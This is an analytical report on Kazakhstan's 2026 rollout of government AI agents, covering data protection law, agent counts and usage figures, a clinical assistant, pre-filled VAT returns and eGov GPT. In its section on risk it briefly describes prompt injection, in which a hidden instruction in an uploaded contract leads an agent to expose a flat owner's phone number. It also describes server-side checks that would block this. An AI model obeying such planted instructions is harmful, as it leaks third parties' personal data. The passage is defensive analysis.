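Kazakhstan's new constitution, put to a referendum on 15 March 2026, also addresses data protection. Article 21 guarantees a right to privacy and to protection against illegal handling of personal data, and explicitly covers digital technologies, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan to Strengthen Protection of Citizens' Personal Data*. Because the guarantee is "by law", ordinary statutes determine most of its content.

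In April 2026 Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov instructed the ministry to prevent unauthorised access to personal data by "third parties and systems", according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *National Strategy «Digital Qazaqstan»*. The word "systems" is useful because an agent can obtain a record it has no right to see without anyone asking for it.

At the same session Bektenov told the ministry to end the fragmentation of state data, create "data lakes" for whole sectors and give businesses access to state datasets. Better data would help the agents, but pooling data also makes it a more attractive target for attackers. The published account of the session contains no explanation of how the ministry should reconcile these instructions.

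### Leaks, audits and the measures of 2026

The media reported a leak of citizens' data in 2025. Shortly before the president signed the Digital Code in January 2026, Madiyev told the government that state institutions often violated information security requirements. He reminded their heads that they were personally responsible for leaks, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *By Presidential Instruction, Universal Access to High-Speed Internet Will Be Ensured*. In April, he chaired a meeting at which officials discussed audits that had found "systemic vulnerabilities" in local executive bodies, Kazakhstan Today's *Government Discusses Cybersecurity Protection of State Bodies* (2026) reports.

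Neither account gives the number of bodies audited or describes the violations. An agency that stores passwords in a shared spreadsheet puts citizens at much greater risk than one that files an annual form late, though both have violated the rules. Without numbers, readers also can't tell whether security is improving.

The main legal response is Law No. 326-VIII, which the president signed on 24 June 2026. It classes organisations by the number of people whose personal data they handle: small (up to 10,000), medium, and large (500,000 or more). Handling restricted data, such as health records, moves an organisation up one class. Large organisations must notify the authorities when they start and stop processing personal data. eGov, with 16.4 million registered users, is far above the 500,000 threshold.

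According to Astana Hub, the law also requires masking and hashing. Masking replaces part of the real data with invalid or depersonalised values. Hashing turns data into a string of fixed length, so a thief sees only the string. Hashing alone is weak protection for Kazakhstan's identification numbers. They have 12 digits, so there are at most a trillion, and a fast graphics processor can hash them all within minutes and look for a match. To prevent this, agencies need to mix a secret key into the calculation.

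The technical rules in force since July add encryption and, for databases with more than 100,000 restricted records, biometric authentication of users. A stolen password is less useful to an intruder who must also pass a biometric check. An authorised employee can still sell the data they can see, although event logs make them easier to catch.

The state now also keeps a register of data breaches. Cybersecurity centres report incidents to it whether or not the organisation concerned agrees, according to Astana Hub. Under the Digital Code, the operator of the government's digital systems then notifies the people affected through eGov or by text message, using information from the data protection authority. Madiyev had also said the government was considering criminal liability for large breaches and higher fines, the Prime Minister's office reported.

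### Why an agent connected to many databases changes the risk

An agent that handles any request may need access to nearly all government registers, whereas an online form for registering an address needs only a few records from a few of them.

If 20 services each have an account for a different database, and each account has a 1% chance a year of being compromised, intruders get into an average of 0.2 databases a year, almost always one at a time. If one agent instead has a single account for all 20, with the same 1% chance, the average is still 0.2, but every break-in exposes all 20 databases. An intruder can then combine a person's address, income, property and family records, which are far more useful to a fraudster together than separately.

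Agents, unlike forms, are also vulnerable to prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can confuse the two. If someone uploads a contract containing a hidden instruction to look up the flat's owner and show their phone number, the agent may follow it.

The ordinary software between the model and the register then determines whether anything leaks. If that software accepts only requests about the person who has signed in, the attack fails. This check is simple for a personal certificate, but harder for services after a birth, because the agent has good reason to look up a spouse and children, so the software has to verify each relationship first.

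The Digital Code requires a government system that requests a citizen's data to record the request in a section of that person's eGov account. This safeguard lets people see how their data is used without having to trust the agent. But an agent might make dozens of requests to answer one question, and few people would notice an improper one. The state can also refuse to delete data it needs for public services, and it can use records on the government platform without their owners' consent, provided it follows data protection law.

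### The case for the rules, and the lawyers' objections

The government argues that protecting personal data and expanding the use of AI support each other. Madiyev said the data measures would strengthen trust in digital services and state institutions. El.kz's *Kazakhstan introduces Digital Code* (2026), which cites the ministry, presents the Code as a move to digital transformation based on responsibility, security and human rights. The government's argument has some merit, since people who expect a leak will be reluctant to tell an assistant about an illness or a debt.

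Lawyers have raised more practical objections. According to an analysis on the legal site Chambers, "systemic inconsistencies" between the AI law, the Digital Code and the personal data law leave grey areas. The Digital Code partly resolves this with a clause that gives it priority over other laws in the digital environment. However, the administrative code has a similar clause for court proceedings, and a lawsuit over an automated refusal would involve both clauses.

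The AI law is also unclear about how the assistants may handle data with legally restricted access. It confines such data to "local" systems, which run on the owner's infrastructure without a connection to public networks. This goes further than the rule against foreign servers. An assistant in eGov Mobile reaches people over the internet, and it may need their restricted data to prepare an application. The ministry could keep the model on a closed network and pass messages to it through a gateway, but the law doesn't make clear whether such a system would count as local.

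Morgan Lewis considers the new duty to notify the authorities burdensome for business. Only large organisations have to do it, but a clinic with health records on 20,000 patients moves up from medium to large.

The most serious criticism is about enforcement. In *Обзор судебной практики по персональным данным в Казахстане* (2025), a review of court practice, Dubovitskaya of Toraighyrov University calls the application of the personal data law undeveloped and unsystematic. She blames unclear criteria for lawful processing, weak rules on consent and poor public awareness, and says this has led to mass violations. The review predates the 2026 laws, and the government can fairly reply that it has since added clearer definitions, a right to object and a public record of who processes data.

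The ministry that runs the AI programme is also the country's data protection authority, so enforcement still depends largely on it. If NITEC's systems leaked data, the ministry would have to record the breach and supply the information needed to warn citizens, while still promoting the agents that run on those systems.

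## The plan for more than 50 agents, announced in April 2026

In 2025, when it was still the Ministry of Digital Development, the ministry set a target of 50 AI agents. Astana Hub reported that the ministry planned to develop them with all government agencies by the end of 2026 and expected them to help around 7 million citizens, about a third of the population. Officials had looked for the procedures that take people the most time and wanted digital assistants to handle them. According to Dmitry Mun, 12 agents were ready or well advanced.

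The December 2025 ITU slides include a "Map of 50 AI agents" that names only twelve. Only 38 projects had approval by then, so 50 was the number the ministry wanted. On 2 April 2026 Mun told a forum in Shymkent that the ministry was creating "an ecosystem of more than 50 AI agents", El.kz reported.

### What Madiyev said on 28 April

Accounts of Madiyev's speech differ on how far along the agents were. The Astana Times, citing the Prime Minister's press service, reports that more than 50 were "currently being developed". Жексенбай writes that Kazakhstan would launch them "in the near future". Both paraphrase Madiyev, whom Жексенбай quotes directly only on tax forms. The Prime Minister's office does not mention the 50 agents in its own account of the meeting.

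The more cautious version fits the December slides better. A ministry could go from the 11 projects then in development to 50 finished agents within months if most of the agents only searched a set of documents and answered questions, but that would be very unlikely if they filed applications.

Officials described seven tools that month. Three were already answering questions: eGov AI, a legal adviser and a tax adviser. Clinics were trying out an assistant for doctors, and the ministry was testing AlemGPT. Automatic tax declarations and an assistant for choosing a business location were still plans. Neither account of the speech gives the stage of the other forty or so agents.

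Later statements describe the agents as finished. In June, the Eurasian Development Bank wrote in *Искусственный интеллект в повестках стран — участниц ЕАБР* (2026) that NITEC's National AI Platform had already produced over 50 agents for state bodies and citizens. On 21 August, Mun, by then general director of Q.AI, said that over 50 agents were working on the platform and 308 were in development across the country, according to Kazpravda.kz's *Искусственный интеллект становится частью государственных услуг* (2026).

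If Mun is right, the ministry met its target four months early. But neither source lists the 50 agents, and the number stayed at "more than 50" while the description of the agents changed from "being developed" to "working", so the figure may be a slogan rather than a count. The figure of 308 is even harder to interpret, because the Russian verb Mun used could cover anything from a first draft to a tool in daily use.

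In August, the government said that citizens could obtain 50 public services through eGov GPT, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Year of Digitalization and AI, Implementation of the Digital Qazaqstan Strategy*. A single assistant handles all 50 services, so they are not evidence that the 50 agents exist.

### Who the agents are for

Madiyev presented the agents as a way to improve people's lives and make things easier for business. Many of the agents officials have named are for public employees. The table groups the named agents by main user, which in a few cases is a guess based on the agent's name.

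| Main user | Agent | Task | Latest stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | eGov AI | Explains public services | Running |
| Citizens | Qazaq Law | Advises on legislation | Running |
| Citizens | Consumer-rights helper | Advises on consumer protection | Running by August 2026 |
| Citizens | AI-Talapker | Helps university applicants | Running by August 2026 |
| Citizens | Consular adviser | Advises on consular matters and services at missions abroad | Named in December 2025 |
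| Citizens and firms | Tax adviser | Explains tax law | Running |
| Citizens and firms | Gas-connection agent | Issues technical conditions for a gas connection | Named in December 2025 |
| Firms | Subsidy agent | Deals with questions about subsidies | Named in December 2025 |
| Firms | Business-location assistant | Suggests where to open a business | Planned in April 2026 |
| Doctors | AI Therapist | Records complaints and drafts a diagnosis | Pilot finished by August 2026 |
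| Teachers | Teacher's assistant | Not described | Named in December 2025 |
| Police | Assistant for operators of the 102 police line | Not described | Named in December 2025 |
| Investigators | Investigator's assistant | Not described | Named in June 2026 |
| Officials | Budget forecasting | Forecasts revenue and spending | Named in December 2025 |
| Officials | Protocol aggregator | Collects instructions from ministries' minutes into one report | Described in December 2025 |

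The December map also names a transport adviser, Qazgramma and ARMIA.KZ, without explaining what they do.

The agent for gas connections could save people the most trouble of any on the map. A household can't connect to the gas network without technical conditions, the document that sets out how a building may be connected. If the agent actually issues this document, it completes a step of the procedure, whereas the consular adviser, judging by its name, only explains one. A mistake would also matter more, since the conditions might allow a connection that the local pipe can't supply.

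Some of the officials' tools help the government follow public opinion. According to the ITU slides, one combines regional reports on the social and political situation into a summary, and another sorts citizens' appeals and news by topic and mood. Citizens don't use these tools themselves, but they may benefit if officials notice a heating failure sooner, for example.

### The business-location assistant

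Several coffee shops or pharmacies often open in the same building or neighbourhood and compete for the same customers. Under Madiyev's plan, the assistant would help new businesses avoid this. An entrepreneur would select an area on a map and see who already operates there. The assistant would then suggest the best options based on customer flow, competition and current registrations, Жексенбай reported.

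Much of the value could come from the map alone, because the state knows which firms are registered and a first-time owner may not. But the registers would have to show where firms actually trade. If a pharmacy chain registers all its branches at head office, the map will show one pharmacy, and areas that already have a branch will look unserved. Customer flow is a harder problem, and Жексенбай's account doesn't explain where the figures would come from.

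The recommendations could also cause the crowding they are supposed to prevent. If ten people ask in the same week where to open a pharmacy in one district, the assistant could send them all to the same location. Checking current registrations would help only those who ask after the first pharmacy has registered. To avoid this, the assistant would need to account for its own recent advice or suggest several reasonable locations instead of one.

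According to the same report, the assistant will halve a business's operating costs during the start-up period. This forecast, made before the tool was launched, is hard to believe. A new café spends most of its money on rent, equipment, renovation and wages, and better advice about location makes none of these much cheaper. Places with more passing customers usually have higher rents. The claim would be plausible if it covered only market research, which an owner might otherwise buy from a consultant. The assistant could still be useful if it kept people from opening in places where they were very likely to fail. The ministry could check this by comparing the two-year survival rate of its users' businesses with that of similar businesses that opened without it.

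### The AI Therapist

The AI Therapist assists a *терапевт*, which in Russian means the general doctor whom patients see first, not a psychotherapist. According to the ITU slides, it uses speech recognition to record the patient's complaints during the appointment, then processes the text and automatically produces a diagnosis. It shortens appointments by 30%, and the Akmola region was piloting it, according to the same slides.

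If an appointment takes 15 minutes, a 30% saving would free up four and a half minutes, or an hour and a half over 20 patients. Most of the saving probably comes from typing less, since doctors have to write up complaints anyway. The draft diagnosis may save little time, because the doctor still has to decide whether it is right.

It also adds a risk that transcription errors will affect the diagnosis. If the software misses the word "no" in "no chest pain", the error goes into the record and then into the diagnosis. A doctor who has just heard the patient will probably notice that mistake, but a plausible wrong diagnosis is harder to notice, especially if it appears on the screen before the doctor has thought of an alternative. Mixed Kazakh and Russian speech also makes transcription harder.

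Officials disagree on how many clinics took part. On 2 April Mun said the pilot covered 38, according to El.kz. Later that month Madiyev said 35, and in August Mun again said 38. Three of the clinics may not have installed the software by late April. The most important figure for patients is how often the draft agreed with the diagnosis doctors reached after tests and follow-up visits, but none of these reports includes it.

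Cerebra.AI, a system that analyses CT scans of suspected stroke patients, was also presented at the April meeting. It takes 5 to 10 minutes, down from 30 before, and had cut stroke deaths by 40% in several regions, according to The Astana Times. Other improvements in care may account for part of this drop. Still, deaths are the right outcome to measure, and officials have given no comparable figure for the AI Therapist.

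### What usage figures leave out

For most agents, officials publish only usage counts as results. In April, Madiyev reported 2.3 million uses of eGov AI, more than 230,000 consultations with the legal adviser and over 5,000 requests to the tax adviser.

The Eurasian Development Bank reports that eGov AI handled 850,000 requests from 297,000 users, or nearly three each. At that rate, the 2.3 million uses Madiyev reported would come from about 800,000 people, roughly a ninth of the 7 million the ministry hoped its agents would help. The bank published its lower figure in June, two months after Madiyev gave his. The bank's figure may be old, or the bank may be counting conversations and Madiyev single messages.

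In August, Mun said the legal adviser, Qazaq Law, had given more than 130,000 consultations, 100,000 fewer than Madiyev reported in April. The figures can't both be right, because a running total can't fall. Madiyev may have included a second legal tool, or someone may have got a digit wrong.

Even an accurate count of uses would be a poor measure of quality, because wrong answers can lead to more uses than right ones. A mother who asks which papers she needs for her child's passport uses the assistant once if the first answer is right. If it is wrong, she might ask twice more before giving up and going to a Public Service Center, which would count as three uses. Some of eGov AI's uses must also come from curiosity, since the operators sent notifications about it to more than 700,000 people to widen the trial.

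In *Kazakhstan Should Test eGov GPT in Kazakh and Russian*, Ahn (2026) similarly argues that a usage count for the newer assistant can't show whether a request typed in Kazakh leads to the right service on the first try. A better figure would be the share of people who got the service they asked about without asking again or visiting a center. The ministry may be able to calculate this share for people who sign in to eGov Mobile, because the same system holds their later applications.

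### AlemGPT's test phase

Choosing among 50 agents poses much the same problem as searching through a thousand services, and the ministry's answer was AlemGPT. In January 2026 Madiyev told the government that the ministry had developed AlemGPT and was testing it, according to Tengrinews' *All public services to be moved to AlemGPT in Kazakhstan*. He called it a "multi-agent" platform. In such a system, several programs divide up the work. One might identify the service, another collect the data and a third complete the form, while the citizen sees a single chat.

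AlemGPT would also check for mistakes along the way and, in a later version, take a person's earlier requests into account, according to El.kz's *AI for public services* (2026).

In April Mun gave the example of moving a child to another school. A parent asks for the transfer aloud, the agent finds the options and the necessary data, and the parent confirms with biometrics. The biometric check verifies the parent's identity but not the agent's choice of school, so the parent needs to see the school's name and address before agreeing. This is particularly important after a spoken request, because School No. 15 and School No. 50 may sound alike. The transfer would be harder to handle if the school were full or if separated parents disagreed about the move. El.kz singled out such non-standard cases as an important test of the system.

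The January and April reports on AlemGPT contain no test results, and it is unclear what happened to the platform. In April the government launched an assistant called eGov GPT. The Prime Minister's office's August account of AI in public services covers eGov GPT but doesn't mention AlemGPT. The ministry may have renamed AlemGPT, or it may still be developing it separately.

### Digital Qazaqstan and the action plan to 2029

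When Madiyev spoke in April, the government already had 20 "roadmaps" for digital transformation, covering 72 sectors, with targets up to 2027. They are mandatory for central agencies, according to The Astana Times' *Digital Qazaqstan Strategy to Define Long-Term AI and Digital Development, PM Says*. A national strategy, Digital Qazaqstan, was still in draft, and President Tokayev approved it on 9 June 2026 in the Republic of Kazakhstan's decree No. 1311 (2026). The strategy runs to 2029 and has three parts, covering citizens, business and the economy, and the state apparatus. The decree makes the head of each state body personally responsible for reaching the strategy's main targets.

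It also gave the government three months to write an action plan. In August, Bektenov gave the ministry one week to finish getting other agencies to agree to the plan. Interfax-Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan approves Digital Qazaqstan action plan through 2029 with AI push* (2026) reported its approval on the 26th, two weeks before the deadline.

The main target for public services is to cut delivery times by at least half by 2029, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Government approves Action Plan to implement Digital Qazaqstan National Strategy through 2029*. Delivery time is a much better measure than the number of agents, because people notice when a permit arrives sooner. But the government could reach the target without helping those who wait longest. Suppose a million people a year receive a certificate in two days and 10,000 wait 60 days for a permit. If the certificate becomes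 instant and nothing else changes, the average wait falls from 2.6 days to 0.6, a cut of more than three-quarters, but the 10,000 still wait 60 days. Separate targets for the slowest services would prevent this.

The plan also calls for more proactive services. In October Bektenov told the ministry to speed up work on them so that citizens would not have to make many requests, according to Nomad's *В Правительстве рассмотрели исполнение поручений Президента по реализации мероприятий стратегии Digital Qazaqstan* (2026). Proactive services depend more on the databases than on the agents. Central agencies still have to move 108 information systems to QazTech by the end of 2027, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan is Forming the Technological Foundation of the Digital Economy*.

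The government's summary of the action plan includes neither a number of agents nor a budget for them. Without a cost per agent, nobody outside the government can judge whether an agent such as the consular adviser is worth the money.

In April Bektenov warned that limited computing power could hold AI back. Alem.Cloud has 512 graphics processors, and a copy of AlemLLM needs eight, so as a rough estimate, 50 agents with a copy each would use 400. Agents can share copies, and many could run on smaller models, which is a good argument for building them on one platform.

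Bektenov also ordered a single pool of AI projects to stop agencies from duplicating each other's work. Ahn reports that by November the government had gone further and told central bodies to stop building their own agents for citizens unless those agents connect to eGov GPT. The number of agents is a bad target for this policy, because two ministries that each build a legal adviser raise the total by two when citizens need only one.

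## Automatic tax declarations

When Madiyev announced automatic tax forms in April 2026, the state's AI tax adviser had handled over 5,000 requests, but its users still had to complete and file their own returns.

The adviser is probably a later version of Tax Helper, the tax consultant listed with 60% accuracy in the December 2025 slides from ITU. Its developers built it because citizens found tax law hard to understand and a new tax code was coming. If accuracy was still 60% in April, about 2,000 of the 5,000 requests got a wrong answer.

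Tax questions are hard for an assistant because the answer often depends on something the user has left out. For example, an assistant can't reliably tell a shop owner whether they have to register for VAT until it knows the shop's turnover. The slides don't show how testers scored an assistant that asked for the turnover first, or one that guessed.

The adviser also reached few people. Early in 2026 the Unified Contact Center, which answers taxpayers' questions, was handling 13,000 to 14,000 enquiries a day. About 7,000 of them concerned tax reform, social payments and related topics, according to DKNews' *A Conflict-Free Fiscal Transition*. The adviser's total by late April was smaller than the center's daily count for these topics. The center has its own AI chatbots for common questions, and people who used those may have had no need for the adviser.

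According to Жексенбай, Madiyev said automatic filling was meant to make doing business easier. He didn't specify whether "all types" of declarations included those of individuals. El.kz suggested that month that, for businesses, the system could collect the data, check it and submit the forms, and a person would only have to confirm. The State Revenue Committee, the part of the Finance Ministry that collects taxes, has since announced a plan for individuals too.

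### The new Tax Code

The contact center was busy because a new Tax Code took effect on 1 January 2026. By the time Prime Minister Bektenov visited, it had received about 135,500 enquiries since the start of January, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *135.5 thousand citizens' appeals received by the contact center*.

One major change was to value-added tax (VAT), which businesses charge on what they sell. They subtract the VAT they have paid on what they buy and pay the state the difference. The standard rate is now 16%, according to LookupTax, which took it from the official text. The rate is 5% for listed medicines and medical services, rising to 10% in 2027, and 10% for domestic periodicals.

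The code also brings smaller businesses into VAT. A business must register once its turnover in a calendar year exceeds 10,000 times the monthly calculation index, a unit the state uses to set thresholds and payments. gov.kz's *Registration of a VAT payer with the state revenue authority* lists the 2026 threshold as 43.25 million tenge. The old multiplier was twice as high, according to LookupTax's *Kazakhstan halves the VAT registration threshold to 10,000 MCI*. A shop that sells 60 million tenge of goods a year could stay outside VAT under the old rule, but now it may need to track the tax on every purchase.

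People with smaller incomes have to work out which special regime suits them. One is for self-employed people who have no employees, do a type of work on the government's list and earn no more than 1,297,500 tenge a month, according to the State Revenue Committee's question-and-answer booklet. A tutor who normally earns 1.2 million tenge a month would exceed the limit if they earned 1.4 million in the month before exams. Tengrinews' *Tokayev signs new Tax Code with VAT hike to 16%* reports that the new Tax Code also introduced progressive income tax, with a 15% rate for high earners.

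Early in the year, 138,000 people had registered as self-employed, 122,000 of them for the first time. Another 454,000 taxpayers had confirmed that they would use the simplified declaration, and more than 7,000 businesses had become VAT payers. The figures are from the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Automatic Pre-Filling of VAT Declarations and "Digital VAT"*, an account of a meeting on tax administration.

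The number of tax reporting forms has fallen, however. Finance Minister Madi Takiyev told the government that there were 28, down from 70 in 2009, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan is transitioning to a service-based model of tax administration*. The accounting firm Moore Kazakhstan counts 39 forms in 2025 and a cut of at least 30%, which would leave at most 27. The remaining forms have new mandatory fields, so fewer forms may not mean less work.

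### How the state fills in a VAT return

The first return the state fills in is form 300.00, the quarterly VAT return. The process starts when a supplier issues an electronic invoice through a state system. The invoice carries the buyer's business identification number, so the system can match the invoice to the buyer without comparing names. If the buyer is a branch, the invoice has separate fields for the head office's number and the branch's.

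The buyer then has to tell the system which purchases should reduce its tax, which is called claiming a credit. According to the State Revenue Committee's *Инструкция по отнесению НДС в зачет*, the buyer selects the invoices it has received, and the system creates a notice that claims the full VAT on each. Before signing the notice, the buyer can change any line to a partial credit or no credit. Only signed notices that pass the system's checks count towards the return.

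The tax system takes these credits and adds data from sales invoices, customs declarations and the firm's account with the tax authority. The data appear with a one-day delay, according to VATupdate (2026), which translated the committee's notice of 22 May. The software then applies fixed rules to fill in 13 lines of the return. Ismet's *The State Revenue Committee of the Republic of Kazakhstan Has Launched a Pilot Service* (2026) reports that the firm can adjust the figures up or down before it signs and files the return.

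Pre-filling saves work at the end of the quarter, but claiming credits adds some before that. Until 2026 the system credited purchases automatically, according to Thomson Reuters' *Regulatory updates*. Now firms must select them before filing the return, although they can do so in bulk for a whole quarter. A small workshop might need ten minutes. A wholesaler uploading 2,000 purchase invoices from files needs at least four notices, because each can hold only 500 lines.

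The committee's list of sources doesn't include cash registers or bank accounts, though the state has data on both. One state system shows data from 1.1 million cash registers, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Smart Data Finance and a Cup of Coffee*, and the state's analytical platform includes financial operations. The pre-filled return for a café that gives customers till receipts instead of electronic invoices may therefore leave out most of its sales.

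Adding the till data would help only if the tills recorded every sale. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan reported that, in a pilot in Astana, the tax authority found that 55,900 of 121,000 taxpayers (46%) had violated the rules on cash payments. In one case, a restaurant had issued receipts that didn't match the number of orders, so a tax return based on those receipts would have contained the same error.

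None of these steps needs a language model. Ordinary software can match identification numbers and subtract one sum from another, and an accountant can check the result with a calculator. A language model would be a poor choice for the arithmetic because, unlike ordinary software, it may give different answers to the same question.

The state could deliver most of what Madiyev promised without AI, but a language model would be useful when the system has to understand a person or explain something. It could tell an owner why this quarter's tax is higher than the last. It could also ask whether a sofa was for the firm's showroom or the owner's flat, and pass the answer to the ordinary software as "full credit" or "no credit".

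### A VAT return with one wrong invoice

Suppose a furniture workshop sells goods for 20 million tenge in a quarter, before VAT. It charges its customers 16% VAT, or 3.2 million tenge. It also buys timber for 7 million tenge and a machine for 4 million, and pays 1.76 million in VAT on them. The workshop owes the state the difference, 1.44 million tenge.

The table shows this return and two wrong versions. In one, the invoice for the machine is missing. In the other, the owner has bought a sofa for her own flat through the workshop, for 500,000 tenge plus 80,000 in VAT, and the system has treated it as a business purchase.

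| Amounts in tenge | Correct return | Machine invoice missing | Sofa claimed by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT on sales | 3,200,000 | 3,200,000 | 3,200,000 |
| Credit for timber | 1,120,000 | 1,120,000 | 1,120,000 |
| Credit for machine | 640,000 | 0 | 640,000 |
| Credit for sofa | 0 | 0 | 80,000 |
| **VAT to pay** | **1,440,000** | **2,080,000** | **1,360,000** |

The invoice for the machine could be missing because the supplier never issued it, because the owner left her notice as a draft, or because she signed the notice that morning and opened the return the same afternoon. If she confirms the pre-filled figure, she overpays by 640,000 tenge. The tax authority is unlikely to warn her, because her return matches its data.

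Claiming full credit for the sofa is an easy mistake, since full credit is the default. It may go unnoticed for a long time because the invoice is genuine and the return matches the notice she signed. If an inspector later asks where the sofa is, she will have to pay the unpaid tax of 80,000 tenge and possibly a late-payment penalty.

Returns can also become wrong after filing. Suppose the timber supplier finds that it overcharged and issues a corrected invoice for 6.5 million tenge. Once the workshop confirms the correction, the system automatically cancels the credit for the old invoice and notifies the workshop by email and in its account. The owner presumably then has to claim the new credit of 1.04 million tenge herself. If she misses the notice, the state's records will show no credit for timber, and her return will appear to understate her tax by 1.12 million tenge.

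This could lead to a notification after a desk audit, in which the tax authority compares a return with its other data without visiting the firm. The committee hopes pre-filling will reduce the number of these notifications, but it warned in May that later changes to invoices can cause them. eGov.kz's *Top 50 Questions on the Tax Code* lists failure to comply with such a notification among the grounds for removing a firm from the VAT register.

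### ISNA and the move to new systems

Pre-filling runs on ISNA, the integrated tax administration system, which replaced seven older systems. The State Revenue Committee now uses five platforms for its tax and customs work, down from 12 systems. Deputy Finance Minister Yerzhan Birzhanov said early in 2026 that processing a tax document now took one minute, down from an hour, and that 250,000 people could use the systems at once, up from 100,000.

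At that point, ISNA and the other new platforms held 800,000 tax forms and served about 1.7 million businesses. More than 87,000 taxpayers visited on an average day, well within the stated capacity. Filing deadlines are a better test of that capacity, because many firms file in the last few days. Bektenov seems to have expected some strain, since he told Madiyev's ministry to give the Finance Ministry faster communication channels and more servers.

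The new systems also created work for accountants, many of whom prepare returns in their own software and upload them as files. After ISNA changed on 6 April 2026, the makers of 1C, a widely used accounting program, had to release a patch to adjust how it exports VAT returns for 2025, according to VATupdate. The patch also fixed other problems with form 300.00. An accountant who hadn't installed it could have completed a return correctly but been unable to upload it.

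### What has launched

The committee announced the VAT pilot in December 2025 for that year's fourth-quarter returns. VATupdate (2025) reported that firms could send feedback through a Telegram bot. According to Ismet, the service was still in test mode in mid-January, and the committee would decide later whether to expand it.

At Bektenov's meeting on tax administration early in 2026, officials already described automatic pre-filling of VAT returns as "implemented", which was premature if the committee hadn't yet made its decision. By May the committee was describing pre-filling as a regular service, and RegFollower, a tax news site, reported its launch. VAT returns are therefore the clearest case of the state delivering pre-filling.

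Two other services were further behind. In June the committee presented a tool that lets employers calculate and pay all their payroll taxes and social payments with one click. Entrepreneurs and accountants had repeatedly asked for a simpler method, according to Kazinform's *Цифровой сервис для упрощения налоговых расчетов бизнеса внедрят в Казахстане* (2026). The headline describes the service as one Kazakhstan "will introduce".

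In September the committee announced a plan to pre-fill two forms for individuals, Жандос reported in *Казахстанцам упростят заполнение налоговых деклараций* (2026). Form 250.00 covers assets and liabilities, and form 270.00 covers income and property. The first version will add only property the person bought or sold during the period, and income will be added later. Someone who sold a flat in Karaganda and bought one in Astana would find both transactions on the form, but would still have to add a loan from her brother, which probably isn't in any state register.

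Since January 2026, the state has also generated a return entirely by itself, showing no tax to pay, for anyone who misses the filing deadline. This spares them a fine for not filing and a freeze on their bank account, according to the Almaty Department of State Revenue (2025).

The word "automatic" could mislead a new business owner. PwC's *Special edition №286* explains that a zero return doesn't remove the duty to file an additional return if there is something to tax. If the furniture workshop misses the deadline, the system will record that it owes nothing, but it will still owe 1.44 million tenge. Firms also can no longer ask for more time to file.

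### Who answers for a mistake

A firm that confirms a wrong return is responsible for it, even if the state filled it in. Thomson Reuters writes that taxpayers remain "responsible for data accuracy". The committee argues that the data come from taxpayers themselves, through the invoices they issue and the credits they claim.

This is reasonable when the firm made the mistake, since the workshop owner knows that the sofa is in her flat and the tax authority doesn't. It is less reasonable when her supplier forgot to issue an invoice, and least reasonable when the state's software attaches another firm's customs declaration to her return. Pre-filling is meant to save her from checking every line, and people tend to trust a completed official form. This weakens the argument, which the committee could make, that she saw the figure and could have changed it.

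The rights citizens have when software makes a decision about them probably wouldn't help the taxpayer, because she approved the return herself. If she relied on wrong advice from the AI tax adviser, she would have the same trouble as anyone a government chatbot has misled about a deadline.

She can correct the return by filing an additional one. If she paid too little, she may also owe a penalty, which for most taxpayers is 1.25 times the National Bank's base rate, according to gov.kz's *Tax Code of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2025). At a base rate of 18%, for example, the penalty is 22.5% a year, so after one year she would owe 18,000 tenge on top of the 80,000 she saved on the sofa.

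A firm's penalty runs from the day after the tax was due. The state pays the same rate when it is late with a refund, but only from the day after it misses the deadline for a refund that the taxpayer has applied for. If the workshop overpays 640,000 tenge because of the missing invoice and notices a year later, it gets no compensation for that year, so owners have reason to check a pre-filled return for missing purchases first.

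Bektenov promised that micro and small businesses would pay no penalties or fines for mistakes throughout 2026, which he called a transitional year. The published account is unclear on whether this covers returns for the last quarter of 2026, which firms will file in 2027.

### Accountants, businesses and the Finance Ministry

Accountants have been more wary than officials. In February 2026 the accountants' site Uchet.kz described form 300.00 as a full tool of tax control and warned that mistakes could lead to notifications and extra tax, VATupdate reported. Uchet.kz was advertising a conference on how to complete the form, so it had a reason to stress the dangers, but the form is a means of control. The government says its analytical tools brought in more than 700 billion tenge of additional revenue in 2025, almost 3% of the total.

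Many of the complaints concern the tax rules themselves, which better software can't fix. A pre-filled form makes it easier for a shop to calculate VAT at 16%, for example, but doesn't reduce the amount it owes. Uchet.kz's professional organisation asked the government about the VAT increase before the code passed, and the Ministry of National Economy of Kazakhstan (2025) replied in June that year. The debate was continuing in November 2026, when Forbes.kz published *Какие налоговые правила нужно пересмотреть для развития бизнеса в Казахстане*, on disputed parts of the code and the changes businesses need.

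The Finance Ministry responds that it is moving from "control for the sake of control" to helping taxpayers. Takiyev cited pre-filled declarations, reminders before deadlines and basic training for new VAT payers. He also announced a "People's Accountant" campaign, in which professional accountants and tax officials would advise small businesses during the first half of 2026. The ministry evidently expected people to need help beyond software in the first year.

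The ministry could show whether pre-filling helps by publishing the share of pre-filled returns that firms change before filing and the share that later lead to a notification. It should also count how often firms discover, after paying, that a purchase was missing from the return. A fall in notifications could mean either that returns are more accurate or that more firms are accepting the state's figure and overpaying.

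## eGov GPT: the assistant that prepares applications

eGov GPT, which the government launched in April 2026, finds the service a person needs and prepares the application. A parent whose child is about to start school, for example, may not know which form applies or which office handles it. By August the assistant covered 50 services, out of about 1,300 in total according to slides Mun presented that month.

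### Is eGov GPT the same as AlemGPT?

eGov GPT is probably the same system as AlemGPT, or nearly the same. In February 2026 the ministry told El.kz that AlemGPT would be the basis for AI assistants inside eGov, which fits eGov GPT well. Pokidaev writes that the government was testing eGov GPT earlier in the year, when officials said they were testing AlemGPT. The steps that Madiyev credited to eGov GPT in August are also almost the same as those that El.kz reported for AlemGPT in January.

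The old name, AlemGPT, is still in use. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, visited Astana in October, officials showed him a self-service center built around an assistant called "alem.gpt", according to GOV.KZ's *NVIDIA Founder and CEO Visits Astana for the First Time* (2026). Officials otherwise call the assistant in these centers eGov GPT. AlemGPT may be the underlying platform and eGov GPT the product that citizens see, or the ministry may have changed the name but not updated it everywhere.

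AlemGPT and eGov GPT differ more in scope. The plan in January was to move all public services to AlemGPT, Tengrinews reported, whereas eGov GPT covers about 4% of them. Officials had also planned for AlemGPT to remember earlier requests, but the official accounts of eGov GPT from August don't mention this feature.

### "My child starts school this year"

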